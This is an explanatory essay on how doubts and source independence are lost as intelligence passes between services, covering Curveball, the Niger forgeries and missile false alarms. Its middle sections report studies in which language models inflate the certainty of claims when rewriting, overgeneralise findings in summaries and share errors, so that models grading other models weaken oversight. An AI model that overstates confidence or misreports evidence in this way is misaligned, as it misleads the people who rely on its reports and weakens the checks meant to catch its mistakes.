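Accounts differ on what happened to their doubts. Tyler Drumheller, who ran the CIA's operations in Europe, said that a BND representative told him over lunch in autumn 2002 that Curveball was "crazy" and might be a fabricator, and that the BND would deny this officially. In December Drumheller's staff and the weapons analysts argued about Curveball at a meeting called by an aide to John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director. The aide's draft summary said that American agencies had judged Curveball credible after an "exhaustive review"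 and put the remaining questions further down. In late January the CIA's station in Germany warned headquarters that nobody had been able to verify his information. Drumheller said he also warned McLaughlin in person, and raised the problem with the CIA's director, George Tenet, by telephone the night before the speech.

McLaughlin and Tenet denied this. In an April 2005 statement, which Prados reproduces, McLaughlin wrote that he could not understand why officers with doubts had "passed up so many opportunities" to raise them. He told the Commission that he remembered no such meeting and would never have let Powell use the material if he had known. Tenet said that he had called Drumheller only to get a telephone number. He later wrote that the BND representative denied having called Curveball a fabricator. According to Tenet, the representative said he had warned only that Curveball was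 a single source whose information could not be verified. Prados finds the two men's statements hard to reconcile with the other evidence.

The Commission did not settle who had told whom, but it concluded that criticism of Curveball "grew less pointed when expressed in writing" and as it rose through the CIA. This may be the most useful finding in the case, because it does not depend on whose memory is right. Powell received the claim without the doubt, whether the warning reached the top of the agency and stopped there (Drumheller's account) or never got that far (McLaughlin's).

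The two services also seem to have drawn reassurance from each other. The BND agreed to let the Americans use the information publicly, and McLaughlin said he took this as a sign of the BND's confidence in it. BND officials told the Los Angeles Times that American colleagues had repeatedly assured them that other sources confirmed the story. The BND supervisor who watched Powell on television assumed the Americans had a great deal of evidence of their own.

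### Reports that outlived their withdrawal

The CIA and a foreign service had already judged one of those other sources a fabricator, and the DIA had issued a notice saying so in May 2002. He was an Iraqi associated with the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group, and had told the DIA in early 2002 that Iraq had decided in 1996 to set up mobile laboratories.

However, the DIA neither recalled his report nor attached the notice to it. An analyst who opened the report had to remember the notice and recognise that it concerned this man. By July analysts were using his information again, and it went into the October estimate and Powell's speech. A DIA official who knew about the notice attended two meetings at which officials checked the speech, but he did not realise that the passage under discussion came from this source.

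Curveball's own reports took much longer to withdraw. The CIA first questioned him about them in March 2004, a year after the invasion, and concluded that he had invented his access to the weapons programme. Some managers had resisted admitting the mistake. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'*, an analyst was accused of "making waves" and forced out of his office after arguing in late 2003 that Curveball was lying. Tracking down and recalling at least 100 reports then took more than a month.

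Conclusions that others had drawn from the reports were even harder to withdraw than the reports themselves. In 2005 the Commission found that American agencies had no electronic way to trace the sources behind a finished assessment or briefing. The CIA's memo on Curveball gives an example. His descriptions had been the main basis for judging that two trailers found in Iraq were probably meant for biological weapons. Once he was discredited, the DIA concluded that the trailers were unsuitable for this. CIA analysts became uncertain what the trailers were for, but still thought the trailers could produce biological agents with minor modifications.

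### When a model's score becomes a sentence

No public case yet shows AI removing the doubt from an assessment shared between allied services. The evidence that it could happen comes from experiments, mostly on scientific and medical texts.

The first loss can occur before anyone writes the report. Image-detection software typically scores each picture and raises an alert if the score passes a threshold. A score barely above the threshold produces the same alert as one near the maximum, so an analyst who sees only the alert cannot tell a close call from a clear one. Shi and colleagues argue that the same loss occurs whenever one AI program passes another a finished decision, such as a search query or a filled-in form. The decision looks the same whether the first program had high confidence in it or nearly chose something else. When they passed an uncertainty signal along with the decision,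 overconfidence fell in every model they tested.

Shi and colleagues consider a single confidence figure inadequate because it does not show where the doubt comes from. They propose also passing on part of the first model's internal state. This might suit programs inside one organisation, but a service that withholds its model's error rates is unlikely to share the model's internal state. A note that cloud covered half the garrison would give a partner some of the same information.

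If a language model drafts the sentence, the wording may not match the evidence, as with GPT-4o's "very likely". *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which models' stated confidence in their explanations averaged 94%, regardless of the explanations' quality.

### What happens to hedges when a model rewrites a text

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of rewriting in *From 'May' to 'Is'*. They gave five language models 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. The models either paraphrased each sentence or rewrote it for a new audience, turning the scientific findings into newspaper reports and putting the radiology sentences in simple language for a patient. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, then judged which version expressed more certainty, without being told which was the original. The table gives the percentage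 of sentences whose certainty changed in either direction.

| Model | Science, paraphrased | Science, as news | Radiology, paraphrased | Radiology, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

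Most of the models strengthened claims 1.5 to 2 times as often as they weakened them. But GPT-5.4-nano and Llama strengthened and weakened science claims about equally often, and Llama weakened radiology findings more often than it strengthened them.

The judging model is imperfect. Belem and colleagues compared it with 129 people on 240 pairs of texts, and it agreed with the group's consensus better than the average person did. But the people often disagreed with one another, so many readers would not notice some of the measured changes.

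Intelligence reports are probably more like the radiology reports. Both are carefully hedged and describe a particular case that the model cannot have read about in training. This is mildly encouraging, since the models changed radiology sentences less often. But turning an assessment into a punchy brief for a minister is closer to writing a news story, the task in which the models altered certainty most.

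When Claude Haiku 4.5 repeatedly paraphrased its own output on radiology, the share of sentences more certain than the original rose from 20% after one pass to 40% after five. That is below the 67% expected if each pass had an independent 20% chance of strengthening a sentence and no later pass weakened it. With scientific findings, most of the increase in certainty occurred on the first pass. Each model rewrote only its own text, so the experiment did not test a chain in which allied services use different models.

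Larger models did not reliably preserve certainty better than smaller ones. On the news task, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 55.7% of sentences, compared with 74.8% for the smaller Haiku, but the full GPT-5.4 did no better than its smallest version. In science, the results for whole documents were similar. When the five models summarized or otherwise rewrote 500 academic abstracts, they changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of claims, and strengthened claims 3 to 11 times as often as they weakened them. In whole radiology reports, they changed the certainty of only 2% to 5% of claims. Belem and colleagues have not checked their document-level method against human readers as thoroughly.

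Telling the models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original level of certainty cut the share of scientific sentences altered in the paraphrasing task from 50.6% to 40.1%. The remaining errors raised and lowered certainty about equally often. A service that checked only whether its model made reports more confident on average might therefore conclude that it had fixed the problem, even though the model still altered two in five sentences.

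### Limits and informal doubts

A summary can mislead by dropping the conditions under which a finding holds, even if it keeps every "probably". In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They counted a conclusion as broad if, for example, it turned a past result about the people studied into a present-tense statement about people in general.

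Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. When ChatGPT-4o summarized them, 65 of its summaries contained one, and the number rose to 80 when the researchers told it to avoid inaccuracies. The Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the originals in this respect. For full medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by human experts.

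The same change of tense would matter at the garrison. The model raised false alerts on 5% of quiet days last summer. A summary that reads "the model raises false alerts on 5% of quiet days" would be wrong in winter, when snow triples the rate.

No simple setting prevents both kinds of loss. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower when they set the models to write with the least randomness. Belem and colleagues found that a similar setting altered certainty more often, mostly by increasing it. The two studies used different models and measured different things, so a service would have to test its own system on its own reports.

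Informal doubts may be especially easy to lose. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) examined summaries of Japanese medical videos and found that summarising tended to remove conversational expressions of uncertainty. Formal ones increased slightly, but not enough to make up for the loss. Many of the doubts about Curveball were also informal, and reached the CIA through a lunch, an email about a hangover and complaints about his behaviour. A model might keep "moderate confidence" in the report but cut the remark that would have made a reader question it.

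Longer chains lose plain facts as well as hedges. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), AI systems retold a text to one another, and two-thirds of the details the researchers tracked disappeared within 20 retellings. When an AI system then rewrote the text for human readers, it restored none of the lost details.

### When nobody knows that a machine wrote it

If a model starts drafting Service A's judgements and nobody tells Service B, Service B will go on correcting for the caution of human analysts. It will in effect judge the model by the reputation those analysts earned. American agencies must mark AI output, with an exception, but the marking can disappear in the next summary like any other caveat.

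Withdrawing reports also becomes harder, because a model can produce doubtful reports much faster than a defector can. If Service A finds a flaw in its garrison model, it has to reconsider every alert since the flaw appeared, as well as every day when the lack of an alert reassured someone. At 67 alerts per 1,000 days for each site, the model would take about four years to generate as many reports as Curveball did if it watched one garrison, and about a month if it watched 50 similar sites.

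## How one source comes to be counted several times

A report that no longer identifies its original source can reach the same reader twice. Suppose Service B gets the garrison alert from Service A in the morning, and in the afternoon Service C reports that the launchers may be preparing to move. If Service C is only relaying Service A's alert, its report adds no new evidence, and Service B is double counting if it treats the two reports as independent.

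### From 27% to 99%

An analyst using Bayes' rule can multiply the likelihood ratios of two pieces of evidence if they are independent. At the garrison, independence means that on a quiet day, a false alert from one source makes a false alert from the other no more likely, and the same holds for correct alerts on days with real preparations. In the table, the prior odds are 1 to 49 and every copy of the alert is counted as new evidence.

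| Copies treated as independent | Combined likelihood ratio | Posterior odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 18 to 49 | 27% |
| 2 | 18 × 18 = 324 | 324 to 49 | 87% |
| 3 | 18 × 18 × 18 = 5,832 | 5,832 to 49 | 99% |

The 87% would be correct for two models that made their mistakes independently. In 1,000 days, both would raise an alert on about 16 of the 20 days with real preparations and on only two or three of the 980 quiet days. But a relayed alert arrives whenever the first one does. Service B would get two reports on the same 67 days when it used to get one, and the launchers would still be preparing on only 18 of them.

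Service B cannot tell from the reports alone whether it has two independent alerts or two copies of one. Independent alerts about the same garrison on the same morning should agree on the place and time, just as copies do. Different wording is weak evidence that they are independent, since Service C may have rounded the figure or disguised the source. The third-party rule may forbid Service C from naming Service A, and Service C may not know where the claim began if it came through someone else. The alert can also return to Service A, whose analysts may mistake it for an ally's confirmation of their own model.

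If Service B suspects a relay, it can include the suspicion in the calculation. Suppose there is a 50% chance that Service C relays every alert and a 50% chance that it has an independent model with the same error rates. The likelihood ratio of the second report is then

(0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.90) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 1.8

This raises the probability from 27% to 40%, well below 87%. Even a 10% chance of a relay would lower the 87% to 70%.

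### The Niger documents

The October 2002 American estimate on Iraq's weapons included a claim that Iraq was trying to buy yellowcake, a processed form of uranium ore, from Niger. According to the WMD Commission's *Case Study*, the claim rested mainly on three reports that one foreign service gave the CIA in late 2001 and early 2002. The Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Bush Administration Claim that Iraq Attempted to Obtain Uranium* notes that press accounts widely identify the service as Italian. The service did not tell the CIA how it got the information.

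The second report impressed analysts at the CIA and the DIA because it contained the purported "verbatim text" of a sales agreement. It also matched reporting from 1999 about a planned trip to Niger by Iraq's ambassador to the Vatican. The match was weak evidence that the agreement was genuine, because a forger who had heard of the trip would have included it to make the story convincing.

In February 2002 the CIA sent a former ambassador, Joseph Wilson, to Niger to ask about the deal. A former prime minister told Wilson he knew of no contract, but had met an Iraqi delegation in 1999 and believed it wanted to discuss uranium. The US Senate intelligence committee's *Niger Conclusions*, part of its July 2004 report, found that most analysts thought Wilson's findings made the original reports more credible, while State Department analysts thought they supported their view that Niger was unlikely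 to be willing or able to sell. At most, the meeting was evidence of Iraqi interest in 1999, but the reports described a signed agreement in 2000.

Allies seemed to provide further support. In November 2002 a French official told the State Department that France believed Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger. The US government did not learn until 4 March 2003, about two weeks before the invasion, that France had based its initial assessment on the same documents as the American reports. French officials have given a different account. In the Los Angeles Times' *French Told CIA of Bogus Intelligence*, one said that French experts had seen "no backup" for the British version of the claim.

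The CIA tried at least once to check for a common source. In February 2003 it asked a foreign service, whose name the censors removed, to confirm that its information on a 1999 deal had not come from another service. The service replied that the information was of "national origin", but that it had no copy of a contract. The CIA had no way to test this answer.

The documents themselves had reached the Americans months earlier. On 9 October 2002 an Italian journalist gave copies to the US embassy in Rome, after a source had offered to sell them for 15,000 euros. A State Department analyst soon became suspicious because an accompanying paper, which bore the same stamp as the uranium papers, described a military campaign against the major world powers by a group of countries that included both Iraq and Iran. The analyst found this "completely implausible". The State Department offered copies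 to other agencies on 16 October. Someone from the CIA apparently took a set and filed it in a vault, and the agency's weapons analysts did not get copies until January 2003.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, received the documents in February and quickly concluded that they were forgeries. They had forged signatures, misspelled words and wrong titles, and cited an outdated law. The Iraq Inquiry, a later British investigation, records that the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council on 7 March that the documents were "not authentic". The CIA agreed within days.

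*Case Study* explains that the mistakes in the forgeries also showed that the earlier reports were based on them. One forged document mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday, and the "verbatim" report of February 2002 had the same wrong weekday. Independent sources often agree about a real event but are unlikely to invent the same error. In April the CIA recalled two of the three reports. It reissued the third, which contained some information that was not in the forgeries, with a warning that it might also be fabricated.

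The WMD Commission's *List of Findings and Recommendations* calls the documents "transparently forged" and blames the agencies for not checking them in time. Even a prompt check in October 2002 would have come a year after the first report. Until then, readers could not see the documents and had only an allied service's account of them.

### The British claim

President Bush attributed the uranium claim to the British government in his January 2003 State of the Union address. The CIA had told Congress the previous autumn that the British had exaggerated the issue, but American officials chose to cite Britain because its claim was already public. The attribution made the claim sound to listeners like an ally's separate finding.

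Britain's intelligence that Iraq sought uranium from Niger may have been independent of the forged documents. The Butler Review, Robin Butler's inquiry into British intelligence, concluded in July 2004 that Britain had information from "several different sources" that Iraqi officials visited Niger in 1999 to acquire uranium. It judged this intelligence credible and noted that Britain did not have the forged documents when it made its assessment. The Intelligence and Security Committee (2003), which oversees the British services, had earlier questioned MI6 about its evidence and found the agency's judgement reasonable.

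Britain's intelligence could have relied on the documents even though Britain did not have them, since the CIA did not have them either when it received reports drawn from them. The Butler Review's conclusion carries more weight because the inquiry examined the intelligence itself, which outsiders cannot do. The British claim was also more modest than the foreign service's reports to the CIA, because it concerned an attempt to buy uranium, while the reports described a signed agreement.

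The Americans could not compare the British evidence with their own. A Foreign Office minister told Parliament in July 2003 that the assessment relied on information from another government's intelligence service, which Britain could not pass on without that government's consent. According to *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002*, a section of the Iraq Inquiry's report, the British government said in November 2003 that it had not shared the evidence with the CIA. The CIA had decided in June 2003 that, without the false documents, it no longer had enough reporting to conclude that Iraq had sought uranium abroad, but Britain kept to its claim. Each government may have judged its own evidence reasonably, but neither could use the other's conclusion as confirmation without knowing whether the two conclusions shared a source.

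### How sensor engineers avoid double counting

Engineers face the same problem when radars and other sensors exchange estimates of a target's position. Suppose one radar places a launcher 10 km along a road with a typical error of 2 km. Squaring the typical error gives the variance, here 4. A second radar places the launcher at 12 km, also with a variance of 4. If their errors are independent, the best combined estimate is the average, 11 km, and its variance P follows from the variances of the two estimates, A and B:

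1/P = 1/A + 1/B

This gives a variance of 2, or a typical error of about 1.4 km. The formula gives the same improvement if the second estimate is a copy of the first, even though a copy adds no information. After 100 copies, the calculated typical error would be 0.2 km when the real one was still 2 km. The network might then reject a good new measurement because it was too far from the existing estimate.

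In 1997 Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann published a remedy called covariance intersection. It gives the two estimates weights that add up to one. If the estimates are a and b, the combined estimate x and its variance P are:

1/P = w/A + (1 − w)/B

x = P × (w × a/A + (1 − w) × b/B)

The weight w lies between 0 and 1, and engineers usually choose it to minimize the combined variance. For the two radars, every weight gives the same variance, so engineers can set w to one half. The combined estimate is again 11 km, but its variance is now 4, the same as for one radar.

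If r is the correlation between the radars' errors, the true variance of the average is 2 × (1 + r), which is 2 if the errors are independent and 4 if they are identical. Covariance intersection reports the worst case, 4, so it never understates the error as long as neither radar's stated variance is too small. It does not protect against a decoy that both radars locate precisely.

The method understates the precision of the combined position when the sources really are independent. The typical error is then 1.4 km, but the system reports 2 km, the same as for one radar alone. If one radar were more precise than the other, the method would use only the better estimate.

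Covariance intersection is more useful when the sensors have different strengths. Suppose one has a variance of 1 from east to west and 9 from north to south, and the other has the reverse. With equal weights, covariance intersection gives a variance of 1.8 in both directions. That is much lower than the 9 in each sensor's weak direction, but twice the 0.9 that would be justified if the sensors' errors were independent.

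### Averaging probabilities

Services can treat probabilities with similar caution by pooling them, which means taking a kind of average instead of multiplying the evidence. A linear pool is the ordinary average of the probabilities. A logarithmic pool averages the logarithms of the odds. With two equally weighted forecasts:

linear pool = (p₁ + p₂) / 2

odds in the logarithmic pool = √(odds₁ × odds₂)

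Covariance intersection is a logarithmic pool applied to bell-shaped distributions of error. The table compares both pools with the answer for independent evidence, for two models with the garrison model's error rates and the same 2% base rate.

| What the two models report | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both raise an alert (27% and 27%) | 27% | 27% | 87% |
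| One raises an alert, one does not (27% and 0.2%) | 14% | 2.7% | 3.7% |

When both models raise an alert, either pool prevents double counting but also leaves out real corroboration. When they disagree, the linear pool stays well above the correct answer for independent evidence, while the logarithmic pool comes close to it. But one mistaken source can override the logarithmic pool more easily than the linear one. If a single forecaster says 0%, the logarithmic pool is 0% whatever the others say.

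The logarithmic pool also works better when the base rate changes. Suppose Service B raises the base rate from 2% to 10% during a crisis while the two models disagree. With the linear pool, Service B gets 46% if it averages the forecasts before updating for the new base rate, but 34% if it updates each forecast first. The logarithmic pool gives 13% either way, so two services that did these steps in different orders would still agree.

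A service that expects some dependence can count the second alert as a fraction of a report. If it counts as half a report, the combined likelihood ratio is 18 to the power of 1.5, or about 76, and the probability is 61%. The fraction is hard to justify, though. For two reports, the service could at least ask about their sources and use a lineage record to help avoid counting copies, but different sources can still make the same mistakes.

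### When different models make the same mistakes

Suppose Service A and Service D have separate satellites and separately built models with the same error rates. Their ordinary mistakes are independent, but the same decoys fool both. If the garrison's commander displays decoys on 5% of quiet days, both models raise an alert on

0.05 × 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 4.3%

of quiet days. They both raise one on 81% of days with real preparations. The likelihood ratio for the double alert is therefore about 19, and the probability of real preparations is 28%. One alert alone would have meant 17%. Service B could confirm that the reports came from different satellites, models and countries, and still go badly wrong by concluding 87%.

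Language models can share errors even when no adversary has caused them. Many services may adapt the same foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers customise for particular tasks. Different foundation models also learn from much of the same public text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg, 2025) examined more than 350 models using two public leaderboards and a job-application screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random from the three wrong options on a four-option question, they would have matched a third of the time.

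Models with the same developer or architecture had more correlated errors. But larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and architectures differed. Buying from different companies may therefore give allies less independence than they expect, particularly if they all buy the best model available.

Suppose two services ask their models which of four units will move first. Each model is right 70% of the time, and the two services get the same answer.

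| How the models make mistakes | Both right | Same wrong answer | Chance that an agreed answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 49% | 3% | 94% |
| Wrong answers match 60% of the time | 49% | 5.4% | 90% |
| As above, and both are wrong on 20% of questions instead of 9% | 60% | 12% | 83% |

In the last row, the same questions are hard for both models. The 20% is an assumption, but the example shows that models can share errors in two ways, by failing on the same questions and by choosing the same wrong answers. Together these raise the share of agreed answers that are wrong from 6% to 17%.

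*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that models' mistakes were becoming more similar as the models became more capable, and that models grading other models' answers favoured models similar to themselves. If Service B uses its own language model to review Service A's assessment, approval may partly reflect similarity between the two services' models. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025) found that different models also gave strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions. Two services' drafts could therefore offer the same explanation for a troop movement because their models tend to produce it, rather than because the evidence supports it.

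None of these studies used secret intelligence. The 60% also does not apply directly to the garrison calculation, because it concerns which wrong answer two models choose, and an alert can be false in only one way. The useful figure is how often the second model raises a false alert when the first one does. Services A and D could estimate it by comparing the dates of their false alerts. Over 1,000 quiet days, each model would raise about 50 false alerts. If the models were independent, both would raise one on the same day only two or three times.

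If ten of the 50 coincided, a double alert would mean a 62% chance of real preparations. If 30 coincided, the chance would be 36%. Both figures assume that the models still detected real preparations independently. The services can make this comparison without revealing their images or models, but it covers only false alerts that they have recognised, so it misses any decoys that fooled both.

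## What automated alerts have got wrong, and how people respond to them

About 73% of the garrison model's alerts are false, even though the model is right on 949 days in 1,000. Someone who reported "quiet" every day without looking at an image would be right on 980. When a threat is rare, overall accuracy mostly reflects how a system performs on quiet days, but Service B's duty officer needs to know how likely an alert is to be correct.

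Real warning systems have the same problem, and governments have published unusually full records of some of these systems' errors. The records cover what the screens displayed, how certain the alarm looked, what else people knew, and why they believed or rejected the alarm.

### American missile warnings, 1979 and 1980

In the late 1970s, American satellites detected missile launches by the heat of the motors, and radars then tracked the missiles. Most of the data went to NORAD, a joint US-Canadian command in Colorado. NORAD passed its analysis to the Pentagon and to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers.

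Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, counted how often officers had to decide whether a detection was an attack. In the 18 months to June 1980, officers held 147 conferences on possible threats to North America, about one every four days. They also held four threat assessment conferences, which bring in more senior commanders, but never reached the third level, which brings in the president. Two of the four began with real events, a rocket body falling out of orbit and a Soviet training launch, and the other two with false data in NORAD's computer systems.

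Four threat assessment conferences were held in 547 days without an attack. If an attack were certain to trigger one, a conference would be about 137 times as likely on a day with an attack as on a day without one. If the chance of a surprise attack on any given day were 1 in 100,000, a conference would raise it to only about 1 in 730. In a crisis with a daily chance of 1 in 100, a conference would raise it to 58%. The political scientist Scott Sagan, cited in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), says officers might have reacted more strongly if the false alarms had come at a time of serious tension with Moscow.

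A second kind of sensor can bring the 58% back down. If the satellites and radars would miss only 1 in 100 real attacks, and they detect nothing, it would fall to about 1.4%.

At 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. One of three West Coast radars had reported that a submarine had launched a missile, which would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) described hearing NORAD repeat "we have high confidence in the system" and wondering how to use the remaining four or five minutes. The rules required the Pentagon's duty officer to start a call that included Brzezinski and the defense secretary, but the officer held back because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing.

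The radar had picked up the falling rocket body. Odom recalled that another radar had reported a "high confidence" track a few weeks earlier, and that the report was accurate because the radar was tracking a decaying space object. In both cases the phrase seems to have described the radar's performance, but someone woken at 4 a.m. could easily take it as the probability of an attack.

The alarm of 9 November 1979 looked more convincing. A simulated attack used for testing got into NORAD's live display, which showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979) reports that the system automatically sent the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that it was false, but within a minute officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the satellites and radars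 connected directly to them showed no attack. Commanders dismissed the alarm in less than six minutes. By then ten fighters had taken off, and so had the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president aboard.

Harold Brown, the defense secretary, told President Carter that the episode was reassuring because people had corrected the machine. He was also supplying arguments for use with Congress, the press and allies, so he had a reason to stress the good news. His account is hard to reconcile with a later National Security Archive headline, according to which NORAD concluded an "attack was underway" eight minutes after screens showed 1,400 missiles.

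The cause is also less certain than in the popular story, in which a technician loaded the wrong tape. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that investigators could not reproduce the exact failure and did not know whether a person, the computer or both had caused it.

### Numbers that NORAD could not see

The third major alarm involved a fault in the handoff. On 3 June 1980, false warnings appeared at SAC and the Pentagon but not at NORAD, whose computer system was sending them. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Brown to Carter, gives the sequence:

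| Time after the first false display | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 minutes | SAC's screen showed 2 missiles, then quickly 200 |
| Under 2 minutes | SAC ordered its crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 6 minutes | SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles |
| 12 minutes | The Pentagon's screen showed 200 missiles |
| Shortly afterwards | A display showed 220 missiles that had supposedly already landed |
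| 32 minutes | The threat assessment conference ended |

NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts to check the lines. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty chip in the equipment that prepared them randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's own screen received its data by another route, so it stayed correct.

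The crews had three reasons to doubt the numbers, according to Hart and Goldwater. The sensors had detected nothing, the figures did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and command posts were seeing different things. A command post with only one screen and no direct sensor data could have checked only whether the figures fit the pattern of a real attack. Service B is in roughly that position at the garrison.

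NORAD's analysis was correct, but it did not protect the recipients because NORAD could not see what it was sending them. Its engineers later added a display of outgoing messages and changed the format of the test messages. A fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated says the centres would keep a secure telephone line open until a review of the system was complete. One centre could use the line to override false data on another's screen. For Service A, the equivalent would be to check both the model's output and the alert as it appears on Service B's system.

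The first repair failed. On 6 June, NORAD ran the equipment in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false missile warnings recurred. New software meant to catch the error did not catch it in time, and SAC crews started their engines again.

People also seem to have mixed up the errors in memory. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* repeats a story from the memoirs of Robert Gates, later the CIA's director. In it, Odom woke Brzezinski at 3 a.m. during the November 1979 alarm to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to report 2,200. But Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* puts that alarm shortly before 9 a.m. The hour and the repeated twos fit June 1980 better, when the first false display appeared at 2:26 a.m. Gates heard the story from Brzezinski, who heard it from Odom, so the date may have changed in the retelling.

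### When it makes sense to act on a doubtful alert

Hart and Goldwater considered SAC's decision to start its engines prudent, even though the warning was false, because the aircraft would have had only minutes to escape a real attack. Whether to act on an alert depends on the cost of each mistake as well as the probability, p, that the alert is real. Acting is worthwhile if

cost of ignoring a real alert / cost of acting on a false one > (1 − p) / p

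For the garrison's 27%, the right-hand side is 49/18, or about 2.7. If Service B would lose ten times as much by ignoring a real alert as by moving its aircraft needlessly, it should move them, even though the alert is probably false. For an attack warning with a 1 in 730 chance of being real, the loss from ignoring a real warning would have to be more than 729 times the loss from acting on a false one. Starting an engine might meet that test because the crew can turn it off again, but launching a missile in response could not reasonably meet it, since a false alarm would then start the war.

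One precaution can also trigger another. On 3 June the Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared to take off because the Pentagon had called a threat assessment conference. The duty officer had called the conference mainly to end the incident by making sure everyone knew there was no threat. The aircraft took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no attack. An ally that saw only the take-off might have treated it as separate evidence that the threat was real.

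### The Soviet satellite alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when a siren sounded and the word "launch" appeared on a screen. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he recalled that the system rated the alert's reliability as "highest". It soon reported four more missiles and changed the message to "missile strike".

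Operators watching for missiles by other means told Petrov they had seen nothing, but his instructions were to rely on the computer. He reported a malfunction instead of an attack. He later said he was never sure the alarm was false and put the odds at 50-50.

Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, offer a probable explanation. The satellite viewed the American missile fields from a low angle, which normally reduced the glare from clouds. That night the sun, the satellite and the missile fields lined up so that sunlight reflected off high clouds may have resembled the heat of rocket motors. The Soviet Union apparently responded by using another satellite to watch the same fields from a different angle.

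Petrov told the BBC that an alert had to pass 28 or 29 checks, and he was suspicious because this one had passed them all so clearly. He may have been right to be suspicious. If all the checks used the same satellite's signal, passing them would show only that the signal was strong, and reflected sunlight could also produce a strong signal. The "highest" reliability rating would then mean that one source had been tested repeatedly, without confirmation from others.

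Petrov also doubted that the United States would start a war with only five missiles. This was useful evidence, but it depended on the false alarm showing so few. Forden notes that sunlight might have produced hundreds of false launches. The simulated attack in November 1979 did contain hundreds of missiles, so this reasoning would not have exposed it as false.

The evidence does not show that Petrov prevented a nuclear war, although many accounts credit him with doing so. Soviet forces were designed mainly to survive an attack and then retaliate, so a satellite alarm alone might not have led to a launch. Forden and colleagues also think the warnings may have gone automatically to the Soviet General Staff, in which case Petrov was not the only person who could have acted on them.

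### The Patriot battery and the British Tornado, 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, two days into the Iraq War, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry, which had access to evidence from both countries.

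The battery's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at the crew. The system had classified the Tornado mainly by its flight path as it descended towards the base. Its criteria covered many missile types from around the world, and the inquiry thought they should have been much narrower, based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. No percentage or other sign of doubt appears in the published account.

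The crew had one other piece of evidence, which was misleading. Military aircraft carry equipment called identification friend or foe (IFF), which replies to a coded radio signal. The battery sent the encrypted signal and got no reply. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had failed, probably because of a power fault that the cockpit did not display. The battery could not try the simpler unencrypted code, which all coalition aircraft used, because nobody had loaded it.

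The crew had about one minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they followed the rules for self-defence. They were also unlikely to learn that the target was friendly, because their main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and they relied on a radio relay through another battery. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

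The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, described unusual conditions for a system designed to defend against heavy missile attacks. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days of fighting, while Iraq fired nine ballistic missiles at areas the Patriots were defending. The Patriots engaged all nine, and none caused damage. In the same period, American batteries engaged two friendly aircraft, the Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, whose pilot also died.

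That amounts to one mistaken engagement for about every 20,000 friendly sorties, which would look very good in a test report. But two of the 11 American engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. That 18% combines two of the system's categories. Crews fired ten times at something the system had labelled a ballistic missile, and the label was right in nine of those cases. They fired once at something it had labelled an anti-radiation missile, and that was the Tornado. One case is too few to estimate an error rate, but the system's success with ballistic missiles was no evidence that its anti-radiation label was reliable.

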